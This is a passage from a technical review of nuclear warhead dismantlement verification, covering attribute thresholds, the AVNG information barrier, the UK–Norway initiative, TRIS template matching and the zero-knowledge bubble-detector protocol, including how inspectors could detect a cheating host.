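In 2013 the measured masses came out 30 percent too high. The team had divided plutonium about equally among three drums and measured them separately and together at several distances. The error was the same for one drum as for two, and at every distance, so the team multiplied all the results by one correction factor. The average was then 106 grams, give or take 10, against a true value of 105. These figures appear to refer to plutonium-240 alone. Because the team chose the factor to make the averages agree, their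 agreement is not independent evidence of accuracy. The 10 percent spread is more informative. With an error of that size, an item holding 600 grams would fail a 500-gram test about one time in twenty, while an item holding a kilogram would almost never fail.

The program assumed that the detector caught about 0.6 percent of the neutrons. Later analysis suggested that the true figure may have been 0.7 percent, which would account for most of the error. In an inspection, a machine that reads 30 percent high would usually pass anything above about 385 grams on a 500-gram test. The American and British specialists noticed the error because they knew what was in the drums. An inspector who sees only a green light would need a known standard to discover it, which is why the Russian builders of the AVNG made four such standards.

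The 2014 campaign covered more arrangements, from all the plutonium together down to a single item with 25 grams of plutonium-240, and Kerr and colleagues report that the instrument measured them successfully. They had not yet tried to show either side that the equipment was trustworthy, so their evidence concerns only accuracy. It supports a wide margin, because a portable instrument with a 10 percent spread is good enough when genuine items contain twice the threshold but a poor choice when they contain only slightly more than the threshold.

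### Passing without being a warhead

Göttsche and Kirchner write that a good set of attributes is one that warheads have and other objects lack. If the thresholds are far below the real values, other objects can meet them too, and the inspection loses its relevance. Much of the world's separated plutonium is held in quantities above 500 grams, and a great deal of that is weapons-grade but not in any weapon.

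The AVNG demonstration provides an example, though nobody intended it as cheating. The heavy standard was oxide powder from spent power-reactor fuel and had never been in a warhead, yet it turned all three lights green. The machine was working correctly, because it tested for plutonium of a certain grade and quantity, and the powder met both criteria.

The lower the threshold, the less plutonium a dishonest host has to give up. If a genuine brell weighs 6 dots and the threshold is 1 dot, the material from one brell could pass the mass test in up to six containers. The host could then claim to have dismantled six brells and keep five. Cheating this way still costs money, because plutonium is expensive to produce. At a threshold of 500 grams, a thousand false items would require at least half a tonne of weapons-grade plutonium, but that is only about 1.5 percent of the 34 tonnes that Russia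 and the United States each promised to dispose of. At 2 kilograms, they would require at least 2 tonnes, or about 6 percent. A country with a small stock would find either amount harder to spare.

A better detector would reduce false acceptance through measurement error, but it would not stop deliberate substitution, because the substitute exceeds the threshold. To guard against substitution, the inspector needs a higher threshold, an additional test, or some other reason to believe that the item came from a weapon.

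Göttsche and Kirchner favour higher thresholds. They want researchers to make measurements less dependent on shape and shielding, so that the parties can set thresholds as close as possible to the real values. That would address the engineer's reason for a wide margin but not the host's, which is secrecy. They also observe that most technical research up to 2014 concentrated on protecting the host's secrets and that the inspector's needs deserved more attention. The choice of 0.1 and 500 grams reflects the same focus on secrecy, because secrecy rules governed both figures.

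### Adding more tests

One reply is that inspectors need not rely on a single threshold. In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (2010), Luke reasons that an item counts as consistent with the declared class of items if it is consistent with every chosen attribute. Luke acknowledges that this approach has limits but considers it "relatively adequate" for building confidence.

More tests do exclude more materials, because a substitute must pass all of them at once. The heavy AVNG standard passed three tests, but the six-attribute system of 2000 was also designed to reject oxide. Extra tests work best against mistakes and casual cheating. A host that negotiated the list of attributes knows what is on it, so the inspector can't treat the tests as independent chances to catch a dummy. In the brell example, ten dummies were unlikely to pass because each depended on luck, but a host that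 prepares for the whole list depends on luck much less.

Extra tests also increase the number of false rejections. If a genuine item has a 1 percent chance of failing each of six tests, and the errors are independent, it fails at least one of them about 6 percent of the time. To bring the total back to 1 percent, the parties would have to reduce each test's false rejection rate to about 0.17 percent. Without better instruments, they could do that only by loosening the thresholds, which would undo some of the benefit of the extra tests.

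### Following the item

Inspectors can also rely on where an item came from. If they watch a warhead come off a missile, put a seal on its container and find the seal intact at the dismantlement plant, they have good reason to think the warhead is still inside. A mass test then only has to detect a broken chain of custody, for instance by showing that a container is empty, rather than prove by itself that the contents are a warhead.

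The 2009 demonstration used custody in this way for the plutonium standards. According to *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, technicians sealed the standards in their containers after the acceptance tests. American specialists checked the test data in the United States, and the operators examined the seals again at Sarov. The US observers also chose which standard the machine would measure next. The lights were one of several sources of evidence. In *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, MacArthur, Langner and colleagues write that red and green lights on their own give the inspector more confidence than a completely closed box would, "but not a great deal more".

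Custody works best when it starts early, because a seal shows only that nobody has exchanged the contents since it was applied, not what the host put in the container beforehand. An inspector who first sees an item in a storage bunker must still rely on the attributes to judge whether it is a warhead. Starting at the missile gives much better grounds for believing that the item is real, because a country that keeps dummies on its deployed missiles weakens its own deterrent. But inspectors must then follow weapons through military sites and along transport routes, where even the timing of movements may be secret. Weapons that have spent years in storage have no recent deployment to start from.

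Radiation measurements can also help maintain custody. Seager describes a companion to TRADS that made a template of an item when it entered the inspection system and checked the item against that template during storage. This comparison doesn't depend on a low public threshold.

### Asking for less

The most effective response to substitution is to change the claim being verified, as the parties to the Trilateral Initiative did when they chose not to identify warheads. Substitution matters much less if inspectors only want confidence that weapons-grade plutonium is leaving a country's defence programme. If the host fills a container with 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium from somewhere else, 2 kilograms that it could have used in weapons have still come under inspection.

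Under this claim, a low threshold reduces the credit the host gets. If a thousand containers pass a 2-kilogram threshold, the host has proved that it handed over more than 2 tonnes. But if each one holds 4 kilograms, the host has given up twice as much as it can demonstrate. The host can decide whether to publish a higher threshold to get more credit, and the inspector loses nothing by waiting for that decision.

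The smaller claim also fits what the instruments can establish. The heavy AVNG standard was a false positive only if the goal was to find warhead components. Its plutonium came from power-reactor fuel, but counting it as weapons-grade was correct. Describing it as coming from a weapon would still have been a mistake, because the isotopic ratio shows plutonium's suitability for weapons, not its history.

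However, an agreement that limits the number of warheads needs more than this claim. Sealing two tonnes of plutonium reduces the material available for new weapons, but a host with enough surplus plutonium could supply the full two tonnes without dismantling any warheads.

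## How the barrier is built so that both sides trust it

A threshold is safe for the host only if the machine reveals nothing except the result, and the inspector can't rely on a pass if the host has installed a hidden switch that turns on the green lamp.

Russian scientists built the AVNG for the Trilateral Initiative to try to prevent both leaks and cheating. Langner and colleagues summarised its specification in 2001, and *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG*, by Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, describes the finished machine.

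### From the container to the lights

The operators have to complete a fixed sequence of steps before they can measure an item. They first load the machine with a container of known radioactive sources to calibrate the detectors, and then with an empty container to record the background radiation. The control computer lets them repeat a step but not skip one.

A hydraulic loader then slides the sealed container into the neutron counter's cavity, which is about half a metre across. The counter has 164 tubes around the cavity, each a metre long and filled with helium-3, a gas that reacts with neutrons. The tubes are set in plastic that slows the neutrons down. A germanium detector records the gamma rays. The detectors, electronics and computers all sit inside a shielded enclosure, and only the operator's panel is outside.

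The specification gives each detector its own analyser. One uses the arrival times of neutrons, and the other uses the energies of gamma rays. The mass calculation needs data from both. A third analyser compares the results with the thresholds, reducing the secret measurements to three yes-or-no answers on the presence of plutonium, its isotopic ratio and its mass.

These answers leave through a data barrier, a device that passes only an agreed signal and only in one direction. A second data barrier handles commands from the operator's switches. Three pairs of red and green lamps on the panel show the result. In the finished machine, optical fibres connect the panel to the rest of the system. They carry light and no electric current, so stray electrical signals from the detectors can't escape along them.

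### Erasing the measurement

During a measurement, the machine holds the numbers that the host wants to hide. The specification allows those numbers only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The programs are stored in read-only chips, and the computers have no hard drives. Both detectors should collect data at the same time, because otherwise the machine would have to store one secret result while it waited for the other.

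A separate device called the security watchdog controls the power. If anyone opens the enclosure while the machine is handling a secret item, the watchdog cuts the power, which erases the data. An emergency switch does the same. The power stays off until the operators have taken the system out of its secure state and a set time has passed.

The operators tested these protections on the last day of the 2009 demonstration. They opened the door of the electronics room, opened the neutron counter during a run, pressed the emergency stop and switched off the main circuit breaker. Kondratov and colleagues report that the computers carried out a controlled shutdown and then switched the system off, which differs slightly from the immediate power cut in the specification. A controlled shutdown needs the software to keep working properly for a few more moments, so the host would have to check that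 software too.

### Open and secure modes

A barrier that is always closed is difficult for an inspector to check (MacArthur 2000). The AVNG therefore has open and secure modes, like the US system of 2000. Secure mode is the default, and nobody can attach a monitor or printer while it is on. In open mode, an inspector can compare the gamma-ray spectrum, the neutron data and the calculated values with the certified values of a known sample.

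Containers for unclassified samples have two grooves, which optical sensors in the neutron counter detect. Without the grooves, the machine can't enter open mode, so an operator can't display a secret measurement by mistake.

With two modes, a host could cheat by programming the machine to work correctly in open mode, when the inspector can see the data, and to show green for everything in secure mode. To prevent this, the designers used two computers, one for control and one for measurement. Only the control computer receives the signals from the groove sensors and door switches, and the link between the two carries data only from the measurement computer to the control computer. As Thron and colleagues explain, the measurement computer therefore performs the same operations on every item.

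This arrangement has two weak points. The control computer receives both the results and the mode information, so an inspector would need to examine it with special care. A rigged program on the measurement computer might also recognise the unclassified samples from their radiation, since there were only four, and their composition was known in advance.

The demonstration compared the open and secure modes directly. The operators measured the one-kilogram standard with the high isotopic ratio in open mode. They then filled in the groove on its container, removed the monitor, closed the doors, armed the alarms and measured it again in secure mode. This standard should fail on both mass and ratio, so the test would have exposed a machine rigged to show three green lights in that mode. The lights were correct, though one run can't rule out subtler forms of cheating.

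The US observers sat in a conference room in an open area, away from the machine. They followed events by telephone and spent each afternoon watching a video of that morning's work. To check that the video was genuine, they telephoned requests such as "smile and wave at the camera". They also handed over objects that nobody could have predicted, including an airline baggage tag, which then appeared in that day's recording. At one point they asked the operators to attempt a calibration with the empty container, and it failed, as it should have.

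### Certification against authentication

*Certification* is the host's check that the equipment cannot leak secrets, and *authentication* is the inspector's check that it reports accurately. Some sources use the words differently; the UK government, for example, defines "equipment authentication" as approval by both parties that the equipment meets an agreed specification, cannot acquire sensitive information and performs only the agreed tasks.

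The two checks conflict because each side wants to be the last to handle the machine. If the inspector supplies it, the host has to search it for hidden memory or transmitters, and the inspector can't be sure the host changed nothing during the search. If the host supplies it, the inspector has to search it, and the host then worries that the inspector may have added something. The inspector would also like to take the machine away and examine it after the measurement, but the host can't release electronics that have held secret data.

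In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) set two conditions for a successful barrier. The host must accept its use on secret items, and the inspector must have high confidence in the result, which could require access to the equipment afterwards. They write that no system had met both conditions in thirty years of research.

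MacArthur, in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, adds a third requirement, that the machine must work reliably throughout its intended life. Engineers had thoroughly studied systems that combine reliability with either secrecy or credible results, but not systems that combine all three. MacArthur recommends several simple layers of protection instead of one complicated shell, so that no single failure releases a secret. The data may be classified, but the machine should be unclassified so that the two sides can share its design.

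Simple parts also help the inspector. The AVNG's builders first tried to assemble the control electronics from individual components, but more than a hundred signal lines made the result unreliable. They switched to commercial modules, each with one clear function. Thron and colleagues note that modules also make it easier to select parts at random for inspection.

Suppose the host supplies ten identical modules. The inspector picks one at random for the machine and takes the other nine apart. If the host has tampered with one module, there is a one in ten chance that the inspector will install it and find nothing wrong with the rest. If the host has tampered with two or more, the inspector will take at least one of them apart. The inspector examines only unused modules, so the host doesn't have to release one that has held secret data. However, this works only if the inspector can recognise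 tampering, which is difficult with modern chips.

### Testing without the real item

An inspector normally tests an instrument by measuring a sample whose contents are known independently. According to Langner and colleagues, the best samples would come from the stock under inspection, but verifying them independently would reveal the secrets the barrier is supposed to protect. The inspector therefore has to use unclassified samples, which may be quite unlike the real items. The four AVNG standards, for example, were oxide powder, while a pit is metal.

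Computer simulations can partly fill this gap. Langner and colleagues also describe an electronic pulse simulator, which imitates the output of a radiation detector. An inspector can use it to feed the analysers many different signals without relying on samples that the host controls. But the simulator bypasses the detector, which the inspector still needs real samples to test.

Software presents a similar difficulty. An inspector can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the program's code, and compare it with that of an approved copy. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find some hidden functions. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) warns that such methods help but may not be enough. It applies differential fuzz testing, in which testers feed a system many unusual inputs and compare its responses with those of another system.

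The barrier also makes faults harder to diagnose. The AVNG specification allows only "OK" or "NOT OK" in secure mode, because a detailed error message could reveal something about the item. The builders of the two earlier US prototypes lost a lot of time to intermittent faults that occurred in secure mode but not in open mode, where they could have seen the diagnostic data.

Langner and colleagues suggest giving the host a private display of error codes, connected through a one-way data barrier so that the host can't use it to tamper with the machine. This would help with repairs, but the inspector would have to take the host's word for what the codes showed. A host that disliked a result could blame it on a fault that the inspector couldn't check.

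### Why Norway joined the United Kingdom

The AVNG's builders and its US observers all came from countries with nuclear weapons. In 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway began to study whether a state without such weapons could help verify their dismantlement. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) trace the project to 2005, when the British government told a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that it wanted to work with other governments on verification. Early in 2007, four Norwegian laboratories met the UK Ministry of Defence, the Atomic Weapons Establishment and VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that works on verification.

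The Norwegians wanted to find out how a country like theirs could increase confidence in another country's disarmament. They had a legal interest in the question because Article VI of the treaty commits every party to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament. At a workshop the two countries held in London in December 2011, some delegates from states without nuclear weapons also said that dismantlement would need to involve such states to be internationally credible.

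The same treaty limited what Norway could learn. *Disarmament Verification* (Reistad, 2016) calls the treaty both the stimulus and the boundary of the project. The two countries therefore swapped roles for the first exercises, in 2008 and 2009. Norway played Torland, a fictional nuclear power dismantling its last ten bombs, and the United Kingdom played Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons that sent inspectors. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, instead of plutonium.

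The swap kept British secrets out of the exercise and let each side experience the other's problems. It also prevented the exercise from testing how a real nuclear power would behave with a real warhead in the building.

### A barrier that both countries designed

The two countries agreed on one design for an information barrier, and each built a prototype. The barrier consisted of a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit made from ordinary commercial components. A green light meant that the declared material was present, and a red light meant that it was absent or there was too little of it. The unit deleted the measurement immediately after showing the light. In slides about the project, Hoibraten (2011) remarks that a barrier's value depends on how much the parties trust it.

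Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module, and could then examine the one removed. After a measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that processed the data, because that module had held the secret. It is also the most likely place to hide a cheating program.

Both prototypes worked in the June 2009 exercise, when they only had to detect cobalt-60. The Luvanian inspectors used equipment supplied by the host and did not authenticate it during the exercise. The exercise therefore showed that the barrier could fit into an inspection, but not that an inspector could detect a rigged barrier.

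The later version, for plutonium, used a simple 8-bit processor. The team wrote its software twice, first in the programming language Ada and then in assembly code, to find out whether one would be easier to authenticate. Ada is easier for people to read, but an inspector also has to trust the compiler, the program that translates Ada into instructions for the processor. Assembly code is much closer to those instructions. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes both software versions but does not say which was better.

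### How the barrier decides

The plutonium version tests whether plutonium is present and whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. An item with both attributes counts as containing weapons-grade plutonium. The 2015 paper describes the threshold as agreed in advance but gives no figure for it.

This ratio is the inverse of the one used in the Trilateral Initiative, so a genuine item has to be above the threshold rather than below it. The Initiative's limit of 0.1 would become 10. The heavy AVNG standard, whose ratio was 0.072 by the Trilateral measure, would score about 14 and pass, while the standard with a ratio of 0.254 would score about 4 and fail.

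The physics behind the test appears in a report from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, one of the participating laboratories. Haugstad (2012), in *Estimering av fissilt materiale i kjernevåpen basert på passive gamma- og nøytronmålinger*, writes the rate at which a detector records one gamma-ray line as

J = α × M × K

M is the mass of the isotope. K is the fraction of its gamma rays that escape from the plutonium, and α covers the strength of the line, the efficiency of the detector and the arrangement of the equipment. K depends on the shape of the plutonium, which is secret. But two lines of almost the same energy have almost the same K, so it cancels when one rate is divided by the other:

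M₂₃₉ / M₂₄₀ = (J₂₃₉ / J₂₄₀) × (α₂₄₀ / α₂₃₉)

The values of α are known, so the program only has to measure the strengths of the two lines. For example, Haugstad suggests using plutonium-240's line at 642 keV and a plutonium-239 line at 652 keV. To measure each line, the program has to fit a curve to its peak in the spectrum and separate that peak from the background and neighbouring peaks. The light turns green only if the resulting ratio exceeds the threshold.

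The team first tried the method on plutonium in autumn 2012, at the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, were present. Each sample held hundreds of grams, and the set covered a range of isotopic ratios. The team then modified the barrier to make its calculations more accurate, and in 2014 tested the new version on internationally recognised standards. Norway and the United Kingdom used the results to estimate how often the barrier would wrongly accept or reject a sample in a laboratory. They considered it harder to interpret a light in a real inspection, where the inspector does not know the true ratio.

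### Why the barrier tests the ratio and not the mass

Norway and the United Kingdom explain that a host may regard the exact isotopic composition of its plutonium as secret, so it might be enough to confirm that a ratio exceeds a threshold. This does not explain why they left out mass, which Norwegian specialists knew inspectors might want measured. Haugstad reports the common assumption that inspectors would seek some confirmation of the quantity of material before accepting that a real weapon had been dismantled.

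Haugstad's calculations suggest why a barrier might not measure mass. Gamma rays alone indicate the outer radius of a hollow plutonium shell but not its thickness, so they can't reliably give its mass. Neutron measurements can supply the mass, but anyone who has the mass and the radius can also calculate the thickness. A barrier that measured mass this way would hold most of the information needed to describe the shell, so a leak would be far more damaging. The barrier would need a neutron detector as well as the germanium one.

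Measuring mass would be even harder before the weapon was taken apart. Haugstad estimates that in a bomb like the Fat Man of 1945, the layers around the plutonium would absorb so much of the 375 keV radiation that an ideal detector would record about one photon in 100,000 hours. The layers in newer designs would absorb much less, but the inspector wouldn't know the exact amount. Haugstad concludes that gamma-ray estimates of mass require a bare pit. The ratio is less sensitive to these layers, but enough gamma rays still have to reach the detector.

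Haugstad also proposes a mass test that would not depend on figures from the host's weapons. The machine would accept only masses within limits calculated from the physics of nuclear explosions. If the lower limit were correct, no country's implosion weapons would fall below it. However, more precise limits would require studies of how plutonium behaves when explosives compress it, a sensitive subject for a state that has promised not to seek help in making nuclear weapons.

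Testing only the ratio suited a project whose main purpose was to learn how two countries could trust the same device. But a pass shows only that the plutonium is weapons grade, so a host could cheat by presenting much less plutonium than a warhead contains.

### Norwegian tests of the published method

The project published its algorithm, software and hardware designs so other researchers could look for mistakes. In *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) ran the algorithm on spectra the project had recorded from several plutonium samples. They found a few discrepancies in how it fitted peaks. They also concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and analysed how other radioactive sources could distort the result.

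If an outside source adds counts to the plutonium-239 peak, the calculated ratio rises, and reactor-grade plutonium could pass as weapons-grade. A host could exploit this error by hiding a suitable source in the container. Extra counts in the plutonium-240 peak lower the ratio and could make a genuine item fail.

The next test used a much more complicated material, used reactor fuel, which contains many other radioactive substances. *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) applied the algorithm to gamma-ray data from this fuel and analysed the same data with PC-FRAM, an established program for determining isotopic composition. The preliminary results agreed well, with some discrepancies because of the other substances and because the two programs used different parts of the spectrum.

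This is encouraging evidence that the calculation works, because used fuel is a difficult case. It is weaker evidence that the calculation would withstand deliberate deception, since nobody had arranged the substances in the fuel to mislead the algorithm. Reistad belonged to one of the laboratories in the original project, so the tests were not fully independent. But they found problems that the project had left unresolved, which supports the decision to publish the method.

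### What the exercises taught

In a third exercise, in December 2010, Norway acted as inspector at an Atomic Weapons Establishment site. The British hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. They would not discuss how the weapon containers were built, so the Norwegians could not judge whether the seals and the radiation detector would work properly on them. The Norwegians also knew too little about the building to rule out a deception, such as a hidden source that altered the measurement, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

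Background radiation was already a practical problem in 2009. Before each dismantlement, the inspectors had to search the room for hidden radioactive material with gamma-ray and neutron monitors, which took a lot of time. An inspector can't tell from a barrier's green light whether the item or something in the wall triggered it, so the inspector has to control the surroundings too.

By 2015, the two countries had moved away from the idea of a device that would suit any treaty. They had learned that the right equipment depends on what an agreement is meant to prove, what the host will declare and what a building's safety rules allow. They recommended that both sides agree from the start on the data to collect, the calculations to perform and every part of the hardware and software. They described their own barrier as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection.

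They also distinguished trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. Two rivals may distrust each other and still be confident that they would detect cheating. The 2015 paper warns that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust for confidence. To study the difference, the project and King's College London ran exercises in which students played the two sides. Reistad counted eight such exercises by 2016.

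### Chips that an inspector can check

Even if both sides design the barrier together, the chip in the machine may not match the drawing. The British–Norwegian processor was simple by modern standards, but Kütt and Glaser used a much older one. They built their barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s. The chip has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a current processor, and enthusiasts have reconstructed its complete circuit from photographs. Kütt and Glaser argue that its makers could hardly have hidden a function to defeat an inspection system that nobody had yet imagined.

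Their prototype detected subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes, so old electronics are fast enough for at least some inspections. An inspector would still have to confirm that the chip was a genuine 6502 and not a modern copy with additions. This should be much easier than checking a modern processor, because the features on the old chip are far larger and its circuit design is public.

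Other researchers prefer to keep modern equipment and protect the data with software. In *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (2024), Negus, Goss and colleagues point out that barriers usually need custom hardware and restrict how and where anyone can process the data. In *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues describe a method for commercial systems that uses machine learning. They still consider a barrier that an inspector can authenticate to be the hardest part of the problem. Software could make barriers cheaper and more flexible, but the inspector would have more complicated equipment to check.

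An experiment published in 2026 used analogue circuits instead of digital processing in the barrier. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* argues that nobody can yet fully inspect modern digital chips, because their features are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. The analogue circuits selected neutrons that arrived within chosen intervals, and the system could tell depleted uranium from highly enriched uranium with high confidence. The paper suggests that similar circuits could work with gamma-ray detectors and neutron multiplicity counters, the two kinds of instrument in the AVNG.

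## Comparing warheads with a template instead of a number

A host that accepts a threshold for mass or isotopic ratio always reveals at least a little about its warheads. Template matching avoids this because the host claims only that each item matches a reference, without stating a mass or ratio.

Cheating is also harder with a template. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, pointed out in 2012 that once two governments have fixed their thresholds, the host knows which substitutes will pass. To pass a template test, a substitute has to imitate the whole signature of a particular weapon. The host knows that signature too, so imitation is possible, but it is much harder than collecting enough plutonium of the right grade.

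### Sixteen numbers from a blurred spectrum

Sandia National Laboratories developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) in 2000 and 2001, building on the equipment that staff at Pantex use to check pits. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes a sodium iodide detector connected to a sealed processor. The detector measures energy much less sharply than a germanium detector does, so neighbouring gamma-ray lines blur together. The blurred spectrum contains less secret information but still has enough detail to tell one type of item from another, which is all the system has to do.

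The processor sorts the gamma rays into 16 energy groups, and the totals form the template. Seager lists a tolerance for each group, which allows for differences between genuine items. Six of the groups show how the designers treated different isotopes:

| Energy (keV) | Main source of the gamma rays | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 172–198 | Uranium-235 | 1% |
| 198–230 | Uranium-237, which varies in plutonium | Group left out |
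| 350–390 | Plutonium-239 | 1% |
| 600–711 | Americium-241, which varies in plutonium | 20% |
| 936–1,090 | Uranium-238 | 1% |
| 2,480–2,750 | Uranium-232, which varies in highly enriched uranium | 30% |

The comparison also leaves out one other group, so the result depends on 14 groups. Seager and colleagues mention 17 channels rather than 16, perhaps because one group combines two separate energy ranges.

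To check a new item, the machine subtracts the background radiation and calculates a statistic called the reduced chi-square:

reduced χ² = (1/n) × Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Nᵢ is the new item's count in group i, Tᵢ is the template's count, and n is the number of groups. σᵢ is the expected difference between two genuine items, given random counting error and the tolerance. The item passes if the result is below 4, which means that its counts typically differ from the template's by less than twice the expected amount.

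Suppose that counting error is negligible and an item differs from the template by 10 percent in one group with a 1 percent tolerance. That group adds 100 to the sum. Dividing by 14 gives about 7, so the item fails. The same difference in the americium group adds only 0.25. The designers had good reason to allow more variation there, because genuine pits of different ages contain different amounts of americium.

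TRIS therefore still depends on chosen numbers, namely the limit of 4 and the tolerances. But these reflect how much items of one type differ, which is usually less sensitive than what the items contain. A host might nevertheless prefer not to reveal how consistent its production is.

The machine also has to protect the template from tampering between inspections. The host and the inspector each supply a random number, and the processor combines the two to make a secret key. The processor uses the key to attach a digital signature to the template, and the key is lost when the power goes off. Neither side can forge a signature, because neither knows both random numbers. At the next inspection, the machine checks the signature before it uses the template.

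TRIS records a secret spectrum, so it needs an information barrier, which brings the usual problems of trust. Sandia is still working on these problems. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with its circuit boards turned so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily.

Another proposal would keep the true spectrum out of the machine. Hamel (2019), in *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates*, suggests that the host place extra radioactive sources near the warhead and a closed box of unknown material in front of the detector. The machine would record only the mixture, and would compare later items with the same sources and box in place. However, a strong enough source would drown out the warhead, so that any item would match. The parties would therefore have to agree on a maximum source strength,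 which an inspector might check with a Geiger counter. Hamel left to later work whether a source could be strong enough to hide the design but weak enough to keep the comparison useful.

### A total that both sides know in advance

Glaser, Barak and Goldston had already proposed a more radical way to avoid recording a secret. They published their best-known account of it, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, in *Nature* in 2014.

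The Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014) illustrates the comparison with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles, X, without revealing X, which is between 1 and 100. She puts 100 − X marbles in each of two buckets, and Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket. He then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. Since he expected 100 whatever X was, he learns nothing about X.

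If the cups hold 40 and 30 marbles, Alice can prepare buckets with 60 and 70. Both totals come to 100 only if Bob pairs them as she hopes. Half the time he pairs them the other way and counts 110 and 90.

In the warhead version, bubbles replace the marbles. Each detector is a tube of gel with tiny droplets of superheated liquid in it. A fast neutron can make a droplet burst into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. The detector has no electronics for either side to tamper with, and bubbles from a second exposure add to those from the first. A generator fires 14 MeV (14,000 keV) neutrons at the item, and the detectors behind it record how many get through. Together, these counts would normally form a secret image of the item's interior.

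Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the inspection in steps:

1. The parties take one or more reference warheads from randomly selected positions at deployment sites, and bring them in sealed containers to the place where they will test the other items.
2. They agree on a bubble count, N_max.
3. The inspector announces which angles and detector positions to measure.
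4. The host works out how many bubbles a genuine item should add to each detector, N_exp. Out of the inspector's sight, the host exposes the detectors to neutrons until they hold the rest: N_pre = N_max − N_exp.
5. The host offers the detectors in pairs. For each pair, the inspector chooses which one to use on the reference and which on the item.
6. The operators expose both objects to the neutron beam, and the two sides count the bubbles.

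The *Nature* simulations used an N_max of 5,000. The other figures in this table are invented:

| Position | Preload | Added by a genuine item | Total | Total if a substitute lets 10% more neutrons through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a thick part | 3,200 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,180 |
| Behind a thin part | 900 | 4,100 | 5,000 | 5,410 |

A genuine item produces the same total everywhere, so the image is flat. The preload is as secret as the warhead, because anyone who knows it can subtract it from 5,000. The host therefore covers the detectors until after the measurement.

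N_max has to be public, but it need not depend on the warhead. Glaser and colleagues suggest using the highest count that any detector would record with nothing in the beam. Both sides can measure that number on an empty stand, so the host doesn't have to publish a floor or any other fact about its weapons. If the parties instead set N_max just above the highest count through a real warhead, the number would reveal how transparent the warhead was.

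In the 2012 version, which had no fixed total, the host would load each pair of detectors with the same random number. The detectors would keep only the last few digits of the count, rolling over like a car's odometer. Each result would look random, but the inspector could compare the two. No such detector existed, whereas the bubble detector was already on sale.

### Why the noise gives nothing away

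Bubbles form at random, so a detector expected to show 5,000 will rarely show exactly that many. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the typical fluctuation is the square root of the average. For an average of 5,000, that is about 71 bubbles, or 1.4 percent.

The fluctuation in the bubble counts could have revealed the design. If the host could put exactly 3,200 bubbles in the first detector and exactly 900 in the second, only the bubbles from the item would fluctuate, by about √1,800 ≈ 42 in the first detector and √4,100 ≈ 64 in the second. An inspector who saw many repetitions could calculate the secret numbers, 1,800 and 4,100, from the scatter.

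To prevent this, the host lets the preload fluctuate in the same natural way. The variances of independent random counts add, so the variance is 3,200 + 1,800 = 5,000 for the first detector and 900 + 4,100 = 5,000 for the second. If the item is genuine, the inspector sees the same average and scatter at every position, whatever the item contains.

This protection makes the measurement less sensitive, because the preload adds noise but no evidence. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) describes a simulation in which one plutonium ball adds about 1,540 bubbles per detector and the preload supplies the rest of the 10,000 total (N_max). Without a preload, the typical fluctuation would be 39 bubbles, or 2.5 percent of the ball's contribution. With the preload, it is 100 bubbles, or 6.5 percent. Using more detectors or repeating the measurement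 can make up for the lost sensitivity.

### How confidence grows over rounds

A host that presents one real reference and one fake can prepare a matching preload for each. The inspector's random choice then exposes the fake half the time. After n independent rounds, the chance of catching the host is

1 − (1/2)ⁿ

This gives 50 percent after one round, 75 percent after two and about 97 percent after five. The probability that the item matches the reference is a separate quantity, because it also depends on how suspicious the inspector was at the start. An inspector who initially thought cheating and honesty equally likely would put the chance of honesty at two-thirds after one successful round and 97 percent after five.

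Testing many items together is faster. In an example from Philippe and colleagues, the host prepares 26 preloads for 25 items and a reference. If one item is a fake and the host has made a preload to match it, the inspector has a one in 26 chance of pairing the two, and so catches the host 96 percent of the time in a single round.

Real measurements can also miss a mismatch because of noise. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, call the probability of such a miss β. If n counts all the objects, including the reference, their result for the host's best strategy amounts to

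chance of escaping = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × β

For ten objects and a β of 0.1, the host escapes detection 19 percent of the time. A second independent round reduces this to about 4 percent. Using fewer fakes doesn't help the host, since one fake has the same chance of escaping detection as nine. With nine fakes, the outcome depends on whether the one genuine preload goes to the reference.

### Tests on tungsten, steel and aluminium

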